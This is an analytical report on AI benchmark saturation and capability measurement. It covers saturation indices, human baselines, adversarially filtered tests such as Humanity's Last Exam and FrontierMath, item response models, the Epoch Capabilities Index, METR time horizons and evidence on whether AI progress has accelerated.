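*S* is 1 if the two scores are equal, and it approaches 0 as they move apart. For a test with 400 items, the effective size is 20. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 88%, the standard error is about 0.095, so *R* is 0.42 and *S* is 0.84. The study classes values from 0.7 to 0.9 as high saturation.

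If the scores are 12% and 8% instead, *S* is again 0.84, because the gap is the same and *s*(1 − *s*) has the same value for 12% as for 88%, and for 8% as for 92%. The index alone therefore cannot distinguish a test that is nearly solved from one on which all the leading models are stuck at low scores. Akhtar and colleagues recognise that a cluster of low scores indicates stagnation, but their formula cannot show the difference because it uses the best score so far in place of the practical maximum.

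An audit of the items can estimate the highest score a system could practically earn, which the index lacks. A best score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified looked like a sign of stagnation when compared with full marks, but much more like saturation when compared with a practical maximum of about 84%.

The effective size also strongly affects the result. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root of the number of items because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have tiny standard errors. With the full 400 items in the formula, *S* in the example falls from 0.84 to about 0.03. When they tried the full size on their own data, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% of them stayed in the same band out of five. Their finding that nearly half of 60 benchmarks are highly saturated therefore depends partly on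 this choice.

Models with the same score can still differ in ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* describes an experiment in which an AI judge compared models' written solutions to questions they had all answered correctly. These comparisons predicted the models' performance on harder questions with about a fifth of the error of predictions from the saturated scores alone. The method was less reliable for some earlier periods, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of 2025. Models may thus continue to improve after their scores on a test can no longer rise.

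### How the human baseline changes the gap

People often measure a system's room to improve against a human score instead of a perfect score. On OSWorld, which tests agents on everyday computer tasks, the best system in the AI Index scored 66.3%, about 34 points below a perfect score but within 6 points of the human baseline. On ClockBench, which tests reading analogue clocks, the best model scored 50.1% and people scored 90.1%, so the model was 40 points below the human score and about 50 below a perfect score.

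Stanford HAI also publishes a chart that sets the human baseline at 100%. The accompanying text describes scores on SWE-bench Verified as close to 100% in 2025, apparently on this scale, while OpenAI gave the best raw score as 80.9%. A reader who mistook the first figure for a raw score would think models had solved nearly every task.

The gap between AI and human scores also depends on which people the AI is compared with. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 scored 47 points below the leaderboard's human score but matched the average tester.

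The leaderboard's counting rule alone could explain most of that difference, because it required only two successful testers per task for a score of 100%. Suppose nine people try each task and each has an independent 53% chance of solving it. The average person would score 53%, but at least two people would solve 98.8% of the tasks. This is a rough model, since real tasks vary in difficulty.

Models also score higher when a question counts as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. On the corrected HLE physics questions, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 78.7% per attempt but solved 91.4% of the questions at least once in four attempts. Comparing a model's average with the combined score of several people therefore exaggerates the gap between the model and people.

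An expert baseline is hard to define for an exam as broad as HLE, because nobody specializes in over a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the answer key, so together they would score 100% by definition. But the experts who checked the exam disputed about 15% of its answers, so other specialists would probably score well below 100% even in their own fields.

The right baseline depends on the question. The combined score of several people is the best guide to how much room for improvement has been demonstrated, but judging whether a system can do a professional's job requires the score of a typical professional working alone.

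No human baseline establishes the highest score a system could achieve, because people also lose points on valid tasks through slips, tiredness or lack of time. People fail more than a quarter of the tasks on OSWorld, and their score does not show how many of those tasks are faulty and how many a better system could complete.

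## How unsolved benchmarks are made and how quickly they are solved

Designers of hard benchmarks usually try their questions on the best available models and keep the ones the models fail. A test made this way starts with low scores however capable the models are, so the low scores are weak evidence about progress. How fast scores then rise is better evidence, and it has varied widely between tests.

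### Keeping the questions that models fail

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) shows how strong this selection can be. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. A question went to human reviewers only if leading models failed it, which for multiple-choice questions meant doing worse on average than random guessing. When a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to alter the question, for instance by changing the number of answer choices.

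About 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts to stump the models passed this check, and the exam leaves out the rest, roughly four out of five. The same models would have scored far higher on everything the specialists submitted.

Reviewers with graduate degrees then improved the surviving questions and picked the best. In February 2025, a few weeks after its launch, the exam had more than 3,000 questions (Fortune, 2025). The organisers reduced it to the final 2,500 in April, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025). They removed errors that members of the public had found, then looked for questions whose answers were easy to find online by comparing models with and without web search. They checked by hand every question that a model got right only with search. They took some replacements from a reserve pool. The final exam has one question for every 28 attempts.

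OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% on HLE and its o1 scored 8.0%. *Humanity's Last Exam* describes such low scores as "partially by design". The scores were above zero because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. If a model has a one-in-five chance of correctly answering a certain kind of question, most questions of that kind will survive a single check that removes those it gets right. The model will then answer about a fifth of the remaining ones correctly in the exam. The organisers therefore warned against reading much into small changes near zero.

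Removing questions that existing models answer correctly also favours models that weren't used in the filtering, because the remaining questions are ones that the other models got wrong. A new model may score higher without being more capable, so part of the early rise in scores on a filtered test can come from the filter.

Scores on more recent benchmarks also start low. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, November 2026) introduced a benchmark that covers eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. The best model scored 12%, and almost every model scored exactly 0 on the finance and legal tasks. The team worked with 14 specialised companies, because it takes expertise to write a fair finance or cybersecurity task that the best models solve less than 20% of the time. If the team was aiming for scores below 20% on the benchmark as a whole, the top score of 12%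 mainly confirms that they succeeded.

Safety classifiers, programs that stop a model from answering questions on dangerous subjects, account for some of the missing points on GDPx, rather than a lack of ability. They lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so Kan and colleagues published a second ranking without those three fields.

Designers can also choose easy tasks because models fail them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) chose simple prompts partly for how surprising it is when a leading model fails them.

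Epoch AI published advice in May 2026 on where to find tasks that models still fail. The classic reasoning benchmark uses text-only questions that are easy to grade and that experts can answer within several hours. Models now do too well on such tests, so Epoch AI recommended giving up at least one of these features:

- Questions can include images, as the furniture-manual test does.
- Tasks can take longer. A system could play a long run of games of Magic: The Gathering, since people get good at a game by playing it many times, or write a C compiler that works as well as the ones programmers use.
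- Answers can be hard to grade where people already have ways to judge each other's work. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions. AI systems could also enter short-story contests or submit articles to law reviews.
- Tasks can be beyond any human expert, as with open problems in mathematics whose solutions a program can check.

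Epoch AI considers all four directions far from saturated. Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, said on the Epoch AI podcast that a task could become a benchmark if someone spends half a day trying and failing to get an AI system to do it.

### How much an unsolved test can show

If designers can nearly always find something that models fail, an unsolved benchmark is very weak evidence that AI systems still have room to improve. A small calculation with invented probabilities illustrates how weak it is.

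Suppose continued progress and a plateau are equally likely. Under a plateau, some unsolved test would certainly exist, so the probability of finding one is 1.0. Under continued progress, designers would still almost always find tasks that are too hard for current systems, so we can put the probability at 0.99. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds by the ratio of these probabilities, 1.0 / 0.99. Finding an unsolved test therefore raises the probability of a plateau only from 50% to 50.3%.

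Tracking scores on a new test is informative whether or not they rise rapidly. Suppose a rapid rise has a probability of 0.5 under continued progress and 0.05 under a plateau. Seeing one is then 10 times as likely under continued progress, which raises the probability of continued progress from 50% to about 91%. Seeing no rapid rise has a probability of 0.5 under continued progress and 0.95 under a plateau, which lowers the probability of continued progress from 50% to about 34%.

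The 91% figure holds only if we chose the test before we saw the result. If we instead pick whichever of ten new, independent tests had the fastest-rising scores, there is about a 40% chance of seeing a rapid rise even during a plateau. The probability of continued progress is then only about 71%. The evidence would be weaker still if the rise came partly from how designers filtered the questions.

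In October 2026, OpenAI provided an example of failure alongside rapid progress in AI mathematics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to agents running on an unreleased model, which solved at least 372 of them within weeks. On average, a solution took as much computing as about three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models. OpenAI did not publish which problems the agents failed to solve, but there were more than 3,500 of them. Anyone who had that list could turn it into a benchmark on which the model had scored zero, even though the model had just solved hundreds of other open problems.

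### How long tests have lasted

The speed of improvement is the better evidence, so the table shows the time from each test's release to the result listed. These times are only a rough guide to how quickly models solved each test, because models may have reached some of the results earlier.

| Test | Released | Best result | Time since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | Above 90% | About 4 years |
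| GSM8K | 2021 | Nearly solved | About 2 years |
| GPQA | Late 2023 | Saturated | About 2 years |
| FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | 87% | About 1½ years |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 53% | About 1½ years |
| FrontierMath, tier 4 | July 2025 | 88% (on version 2) | About 1 year |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | January 2026 | 2 problems solved | About 6 months |
| First Proof, second batch | June 2026 | 6 or 7 out of 10 | At first test |
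| FrontierMath Erdős | September 2026 | 3% | At first test |
| GDPx | November 2026 | 12% | At first test |

ImageNet, a collection of photographs for systems to label, dates from 2009 and is older than any of these. Akhtar and colleagues report that most new models now score near its ceiling.

By the time HLE came out, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, an exam that covers a broad range of academic subjects. This was one reason HLE's organisers made a harder exam. In 2021, an OpenAI model scored 55% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that the researchers were elated, although children aged nine to 12 had scored 60%. OpenAI's top model handled the same test easily in 2023. Epoch AI found in 2026 that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got one GSM8K question wrong, but it is more or less a trick question that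 people get wrong too.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stayed difficult for AI models for an unusually long time. It was released before the first reasoning models, and scores jumped when OpenAI's o1 arrived. But while o1 saturated some supposedly hard mathematics tests, Burnham argued on the Epoch AI podcast that models did not saturate GPQA until about two years after its release. He credited the effort that went into making it. Experts tried each other's questions, which showed that the chemistry questions were very hard even for physicists.

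By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored about 93% on GPQA Diamond, a version of the test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that the testing company Vals AI got this figure by letting an older Claude model answer whenever Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to about 56%. Someone who saw only the lower score could have mistaken the effect of a safety policy for a gap in scientific ability.

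HLE scores rose quickly and then more slowly. Within weeks of the launch, OpenAI's deep research agent scored 26.6%, up from about 9% for the previous leaders. The agent could search the web, and the organisers had not yet removed the questions that were easy to look up, so some of the jump may have come from search. A year later, on 12 February 2026, the record was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Claude Fable 5 later scored 53% despite refusing 9% of the questions. The organisers had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, so progress was slightly slower than that. Faulty questions also lower scores, limiting the practical maximum to about 85%.

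Testing companies have since replaced HLE with new selections of questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists HLE, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, as legacy tests in version 5.0 of the company's index. The index now uses a 1,000-question set called HLE-Diamond and a hard subset of 40 of the 70 problems in the second version of the physics test CritPt. Readers who compare scores across such changes could easily mistake the effect of harder questions for a slowdown in AI progress.

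Scores on FrontierMath rose much faster than scores on HLE. FrontierMath has 300 mathematics problems in tiers 1 to 3, which can take experts hours or days, and 50 harder ones in tier 4. In autumn 2024, the best models solved about 2% of problems like these. By October 2025, GPT-5 Pro had solved 6 of the 48 private problems in tier 4, according to Newsinfo.ru's *ИИ решает задачи, на которые учёные тратят месяцы*. It solved six in each of two runs, and eight different problems in total.

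That same month, an Epoch AI newsletter listed in *AI in math* reported that models had solved 57% of FrontierMath at least once, and estimated that the models of the day could solve less than 70%. Claude Fable 5, from the next generation, scored 87% on tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on a second version of tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on tier 4. The estimate may have been right about the models it covered, but it would have been a poor forecast of later models' scores.

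One possible reason to discount the FrontierMath results is that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it (Our World in Data, *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models*, 2026). This might have helped OpenAI's models, but it does not explain the highest scores, which came from an Anthropic model.

For First Proof, a team of mathematicians collects research problems from colleagues in many fields and pays experts to grade the proofs. The second batch, in June 2026, had ten problems. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five, and a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University solved six or seven. The totals are uncertain because the graders accepted proofs with minor, easily repaired flaws, and some proofs were borderline. The winning system used the same GPT model at its core but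 could consult models from other companies when it got stuck, so the two extra solutions show what a better harness could add. A February pilot had mixed results, but its problems were less varied and its rules for entrants were looser, so comparing the rounds doesn't give a reliable rate of progress.

FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, so the score was zero when the pilot began in January 2026. Mathematician Will Brian contributed a conjecture from a 2019 paper with Paul Larson that neither of them had been able to settle. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that AI solved it and that Brian planned to publish the result. El lado del mal's *FrontierMath* (2026) reports that four model versions from three companies solved the problem, though Brian had placed it in the category "Moderately Interesting" and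 thought that strong mathematicians could have solved it within months. Epoch AI announced a second solution that summer, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

It is hard to estimate a rate from two solutions, partly because the problems differ so much in importance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives another reason for keeping a fixed list, which is that it also records the problems AI fails to solve, while news reports cover the ones it solves. Even the most impressive AI results up to July 2026 applied known techniques, and the list may eventually show whether AI can develop new theory.

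The record suggests that low starting scores often rise quickly, but most of these tests have answers that are easy to check. Mint points out that models can learn from their mistakes in mathematics because answers are right or wrong. Clear answers make a subject convenient for both testing and training, so tests that have them probably get solved faster than work that only an expert can judge.

### What predicts saturation

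Individual histories can mislead because people remember the benchmarks that models solved dramatically. Akhtar and colleagues collected data on 60 text-only benchmarks and found that 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the highest band. They then looked for features that predicted which benchmarks would saturate.

Age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though the trend across age groups was modest and not statistically significant. The figure for the youngest group may be more striking, because it means that many benchmarks stop separating the top models within two years. The study's index also counts stagnation, so these percentages are not shares of solved benchmarks.

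The other main predictor was size. Tests with more items had lower saturation, which is partly why Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests. However, the formula for the saturation index includes the number of items. In the earlier example with scores of 92% and 88%, increasing the test from 400 items to 40,000 would cut the index from 0.84 to 0.17, which counts as low, even if the scores stayed the same. Larger tests measure small differences more precisely, but their lower saturation does not show that models take longer to solve them.

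Several features that designers hope will protect a test from saturation made no clear difference. Tests with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, although only four of the 60 were private, too few to rule out a benefit. Tests that require written answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice tests, and popularity made no difference once the researchers accounted for a test's age. Multilingual tests looked more durable, but they were also newer, which may explain the difference.

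Having experts choose the questions seemed to help benchmarks stay unsolved for longer. Expert-made benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, including the first ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, remained unsaturated after long exposure.

The sample does not represent all benchmarks. Tests taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports, and every test needed a reasonably current leaderboard with several models. A hard test that developers ignored would therefore be missing from the study.

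### Tests that have moved slowly

FrontierMath Erdős was designed to be very hard. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of the many hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, picked 68 unsolved ones that he considered both important and difficult. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the rules and first results. A system has 72 hours and a $300 computing budget for each problem, and it has to write its proof in Lean so that a computer can check it. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none.

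Epoch AI then let GPT-6 Astra make further attempts, with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. This raised the number of solved problems to five and the cost from about $20,000 to more than $220,000. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, for as little as $47, but it also made 172 attempts at the problems that remained unsolved. Some problems were therefore easy for the model, while most of the others seemed too hard for it even with several times the money.

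A score of 3% still understates what AI systems can do with problems of this kind. Bloom estimated that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of the same calibre by August, but the list includes only problems that were still open. The Lean requirement also adds work that human mathematicians normally skip. An OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. A system could find a correct proof but use up its budget before translating it into Lean.

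SimpleBench tests common sense with questions that are easy to get wrong through carelessness. Scores on it have risen steadily, and Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that models had come close to the average human score over a year and a half. It expected the remaining mistakes to matter little in practice, because a system doing a larger task would probably notice them later. This is a guess about how systems behave at work, which SimpleBench scores cannot test.

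There is less evidence about how well AI systems learn from experience over many games. Epoch AI thought the existing results were negative but "surprisingly patchy". If AI systems do learn poorly from experience, that could limit them in many kinds of work, so a good test of this ability would be more informative than another set of exam questions.

Progress can also stop because someone decides to end the work. On the Epoch AI podcast, Tom Adamczewski discussed an experiment in which Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had AI write a C compiler. Carlini stopped the experiment when attempts to make the compiler more efficient seemed to be introducing bugs. Adamczewski did not know whether the system had reached its limit or Carlini didn't want to spend more than about $20,000.

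Benchmarks that have stayed unsolved for a long time are better evidence of a limit than new ones, because developers have had time to work on them. The evidence is strongest if several generations of models fail the same valid questions despite large budgets and good harnesses. FrontierMath Erdős and GDPx are too new to meet that standard, and SimpleBench doesn't meet it because its scores kept rising. HLE comes closer, though its scores also rose and some of the points that models still miss are impossible to earn.

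### Running out of tests that models fail

Some evaluators worry instead that models will soon pass every test they can make. Failures are useful for safety because they help set an upper bound on what a system can do. If a model fails every step of a dangerous task, even with a good harness and plenty of compute, it probably cannot do the whole task. If it passes every available test, the scores no longer set an upper bound.

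The hosts of the Epoch AI podcast said that most benchmarks now last only months, and the best ones a year or two. Adamczewski had expected MirrorCode to be very difficult, but models could do many of its early tasks before it came out. Harder tests also take more work to make. If three experts each attempt 40 tasks that take 40 hours, the human baseline alone requires 4,800 hours of work, and models can improve a lot before it is finished.

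Unsolved tests could become scarce even if AI systems still had much room to improve. The number of unsolved tests at any time is roughly the number released each year multiplied by the years each one stays unsolved. If designers release 20 hard tests a year and each stays unsolved for 18 months, about 30 are unsolved at once. If faster progress shortens that time to six months, the number falls to about 10. It also falls if hard tests become so expensive that designers make fewer of them. If progress stopped, unsolved tests would accumulate.

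To turn a task that AI systems fail into a benchmark, someone also has to state it fairly, grade the results at a reasonable cost and collect enough examples to compare models. Burnham said that the main difficulty with FrontierMath: Open Problems was thinking of suitable problems, since each has to be unsolved, interesting and easy for a program to check. Many things that AI systems cannot do fail at least one such condition and never become a benchmark. Such failures still exist. When Epoch AI tried models on real tasks from its own work, none met its standard for an employee.

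Evaluators have some ways to keep up. MirrorCode could in principle grow from programs of 100,000 lines to projects the size of the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. Adamczewski guessed that AI tools had already doubled the speed of his work on benchmarks. Burnham suggested releasing a few hard tasks early to see whether models can do them before building the rest. He also argued that society could afford to spend more on tests as AI companies' revenue grows.

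Burnham thinks a test is useful even if models solve it on the day it is released, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a measurement. Such a test is less useful for finding the upper limit of a model's abilities, since it shows only that the limit is above the test's level.

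## Telling a slowdown from a test that is running out of range

Scores usually rise more slowly near the top of a test, even if models keep improving at the same rate. A flattening score can therefore mean that progress is slowing or that the test has few points left to gain. Researchers try to distinguish the two with item response models, which jointly estimate each system's ability and each task's difficulty from test results.

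### Steady progress on a test with a maximum score

For a single benchmark, the formula is

score = logistic(*a*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* is its steepness. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), converts any number *x* into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. On a steep test, a small difference in capability makes a large difference to the score.

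Suppose *a* is 1 and the best model gains exactly one unit of capability every year.

| Year | *C* − *D* | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 27% | |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 95% | 7 |

The yearly gain in points falls by more than two thirds, even though capability rises as fast as before. Near the bottom of the curve, the same steady progress looks like acceleration. If the first model had been three units weaker, the first four scores would have been 2%, 5%, 12% and 27%. The jump on ARC-AGI-2 from below 5% to above 50% is therefore weak evidence that progress sped up.

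The steepness, *a*, also affects how progress looks. With *a* at 2, the first four scores are 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%, which looks like a breakthrough followed by a halt. With *a* at 0.5, they are 38%, 50%, 62% and 73%, which looks like a slow climb.

Rearranging the formula gives capability as *C* = *D* + ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) / *a*, where *s* is the score. For the scores in the table, the recovered capability rises by the same amount each year. In a real slowdown, the recovered gains would shrink. For example, if the gain in capability halved each year, from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the scores would be 27%, 50%, 62%, 68% and 71%.

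The calculation fails if we assume the wrong maximum. On a test with a practical maximum of 85%, about the figure suggested for Humanity's Last Exam, the steady progress in the table would produce scores of 23%, 43%, 62%, 75% and 81%. Someone who took the maximum to be 100% would calculate yearly gains of 0.91, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.36 units and wrongly conclude that progress had slowed. Rescaling each score first, as (score − guessing rate) / (practical maximum − guessing rate), corrects this error.

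### S-shaped curves before they bend

Measures with no fixed maximum raise a different problem. The length of tasks that AI systems can complete, for example, could in principle keep growing, or it could follow an S-shaped curve, growing almost exponentially at first and then levelling off at some limit. The early part of such a curve does not show where that limit is.

The simplest S-shaped curve is *y* = *L* / (1 + e^(−(*t* − *t*₀))), where *L* is the limit and *t*₀ is the time at which *y* reaches half of it. Long before *t*₀, this is almost exactly *L* × e^(−*t*₀) × e^*t*. We can therefore estimate the product *L* × e^(−*t*₀) from early data, but not *L* or *t*₀ separately. A curve with a limit ten times as high and a midpoint about 2.3 years later looks nearly the same early on.

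| Year | Value if the limit is 100 | Value if the limit is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 11.9 | 13.4 |
| 6 | 50 | 91 |
| 8 | 88 | 425 |

After three years the two curves differ by about 4%, far less than the uncertainty in most measurements of AI capability. By the time the difference is obvious, the lower curve is close to its halfway point.

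A trend that has not yet bent still gives some information about its limit. On this curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to *y* / *L*, so growth is 10% slower at a tenth of the limit and 50% slower at half of it. If we can rule out a 10% slowdown, the limit is more than ten times the present level. But this holds only for this curve, and a real trend could stop much more suddenly, for instance if money ran out.

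### How the ECI joins many tests

A single test covers a narrow range of capability. With a steepness of 1, a model's score rises from 5% to 95% over about six units of capability, and outside that range it hardly changes. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range by combining scores from about 50 benchmarks and 200 models. Most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks, so the index has to compare them through other models that have scores on several.

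Suppose models A and B take an old test with a steepness of 1 and score 27% and 88%. The formula puts B three units ahead of A. B then scores 27% on a harder test of the same steepness, and a newer model, C, scores 50%. C is one unit ahead of B, and so four units ahead of A, although A and C never took the same test. Epoch AI does this for all the scores at once by finding the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that fit them best.

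The ECI's zero point and unit size are conventions. Gregory Lewis mentions in *General capability* that GPT-5 originally had an ECI of 2.7 and now has 150, because Epoch AI changed the scale. A model with an ECI of 165 is therefore not 10% more capable than GPT-5 in any useful sense.

The individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI puts Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 and OpenAI's o3, released about two weeks later, at 147.1, but their 90% intervals overlap. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the 2.5-point gap between the two scores is about two months of progress. A pause of a few months or a short burst of faster progress would therefore be hard to detect.

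Combining tests into an index only delays the point at which models reach the ceiling. If the newest models scored near the maximum on every test in the index, their estimated capabilities would depend on a few mistakes. The index therefore needs a supply of harder tests that the best models still partly fail.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR measures difficulty directly, by the time a task takes people. A model's time horizon is the human working time of tasks that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure:

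1. People complete the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. The model attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The chance of success is logistic(*a*(log *h* − log *t*)), where *h* is the time horizon and *t* is the human time. This is the formula for a benchmark score, with log *h* as the capability and log *t* as the difficulty. If *h* is four hours and each doubling of task length counts as one unit, the model should succeed on 73% of two-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks.

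The horizon also depends on whose completion times METR uses. Lewis notes that METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the outside testers on some tasks that involved maintaining METR's own code. Using the engineers' times would make the horizon on such tasks a tenth as long. The growth rate would stay the same if the engineers were ten times as fast at every task length.

To locate the 50% point precisely, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. If a suite's ten longest tasks each take people 16 hours, a model with a four-hour horizon should solve about one of them, and a model with a 16-hour horizon should solve five. Models with horizons of 64 and 256 hours should solve about nine and ten. Quadrupling the horizon from four hours to 16 adds four solved tasks, but quadrupling it from 64 to 256 adds only one, and chance can easily account for a difference of one task.

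METR's suite reached this point with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is nearly four doublings above the bottom, or about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The estimate was twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, so it looked like a sharp acceleration. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

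METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit of over 20 hours that it attributed to limited test data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In January 2026, METR re-estimated 14 models on a larger suite, and most of the new values fell within the old intervals (METR, 2026). Later that year, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, at the upper edge of what METR could measure, and METR warned about noise, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite had reached its limit only at 50% success and still had plenty of room to measure progress at 80%.

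Fitting one curve to the whole suite also means that a model can get a lower horizon by solving more tasks. Lewis reports that counting Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%. The change steepens the fitted curve, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a revised set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on work relevant to AI research and development. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that are more open-ended and others that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

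The exponential trend continued on the longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows tenfold a year, compared with about threefold at METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling.

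This bears on Lee's question from the spring, because if the high estimate for Opus 4.6 had been mostly luck, harder tasks would probably have brought the trend back down. A forum post from earlier in 2026, also called *METR Time Horizons*, had already calculated growth of about ten times a year. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computation. Growth had not slowed by November, though the prediction also covers 2027.

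The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

But performance on these tasks is still improving. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work, so the two reports conflict unless a design can just pass METR's rating and still be useless to its staff. A growth rate is hard to calculate from a few broad grades and a small number of tasks. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects that trends will remain difficult to establish on tasks that are hard to check. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed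 the more open-ended tests, was not surprised that models fall short on them.

Figures from OpenAI staff's own work allow a rough comparison. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the completion rate rose from 13% to 35%. These rates are far below what a horizon of a working week would suggest. But under the item response formula, with a steepness of 1, the two increases equal gains of 1.0 and 1.3 units in well under a year. By this measure, progress was slightly faster on the longer tasks, although their completion rate rose by one percentage point less. OpenAI warns that its staff may also have changed the kinds of task they gave the agents, which would affect both figures.

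### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A few unusual releases can make a chart appear to bend upwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) describes a more careful test on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks that includes FrontierMath, and an index from WeirdML V2, in which models have five attempts to submit working code.

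Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve. The slowest was a single straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress, and the fastest was a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than looking for the closest fit, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly.

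Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the ECI, Epoch AI gives rates of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

The data cannot fully show whether progress sped up once, from one steady rate to a higher one, or keeps accelerating. On individual measures, several curves that keep accelerating predicted about as well as the two straight lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The choice of curve makes little difference to a forecast six months ahead but a great deal over five years. In that time, a straight line at 14 points a year adds 70 points, while a hyperbola may reach infinity.

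A company that splits one improvement into several releases produces more new records, which can also distort the result. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, one of which counts only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and reached the same overall conclusions with each.

Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test gives models few attempts and no external tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in recent reinforcement learning. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect. The result is therefore weak evidence against a general speed-up.

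The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, and progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's later results on judgement are consistent with this, but they do not include a rate of progress to compare.

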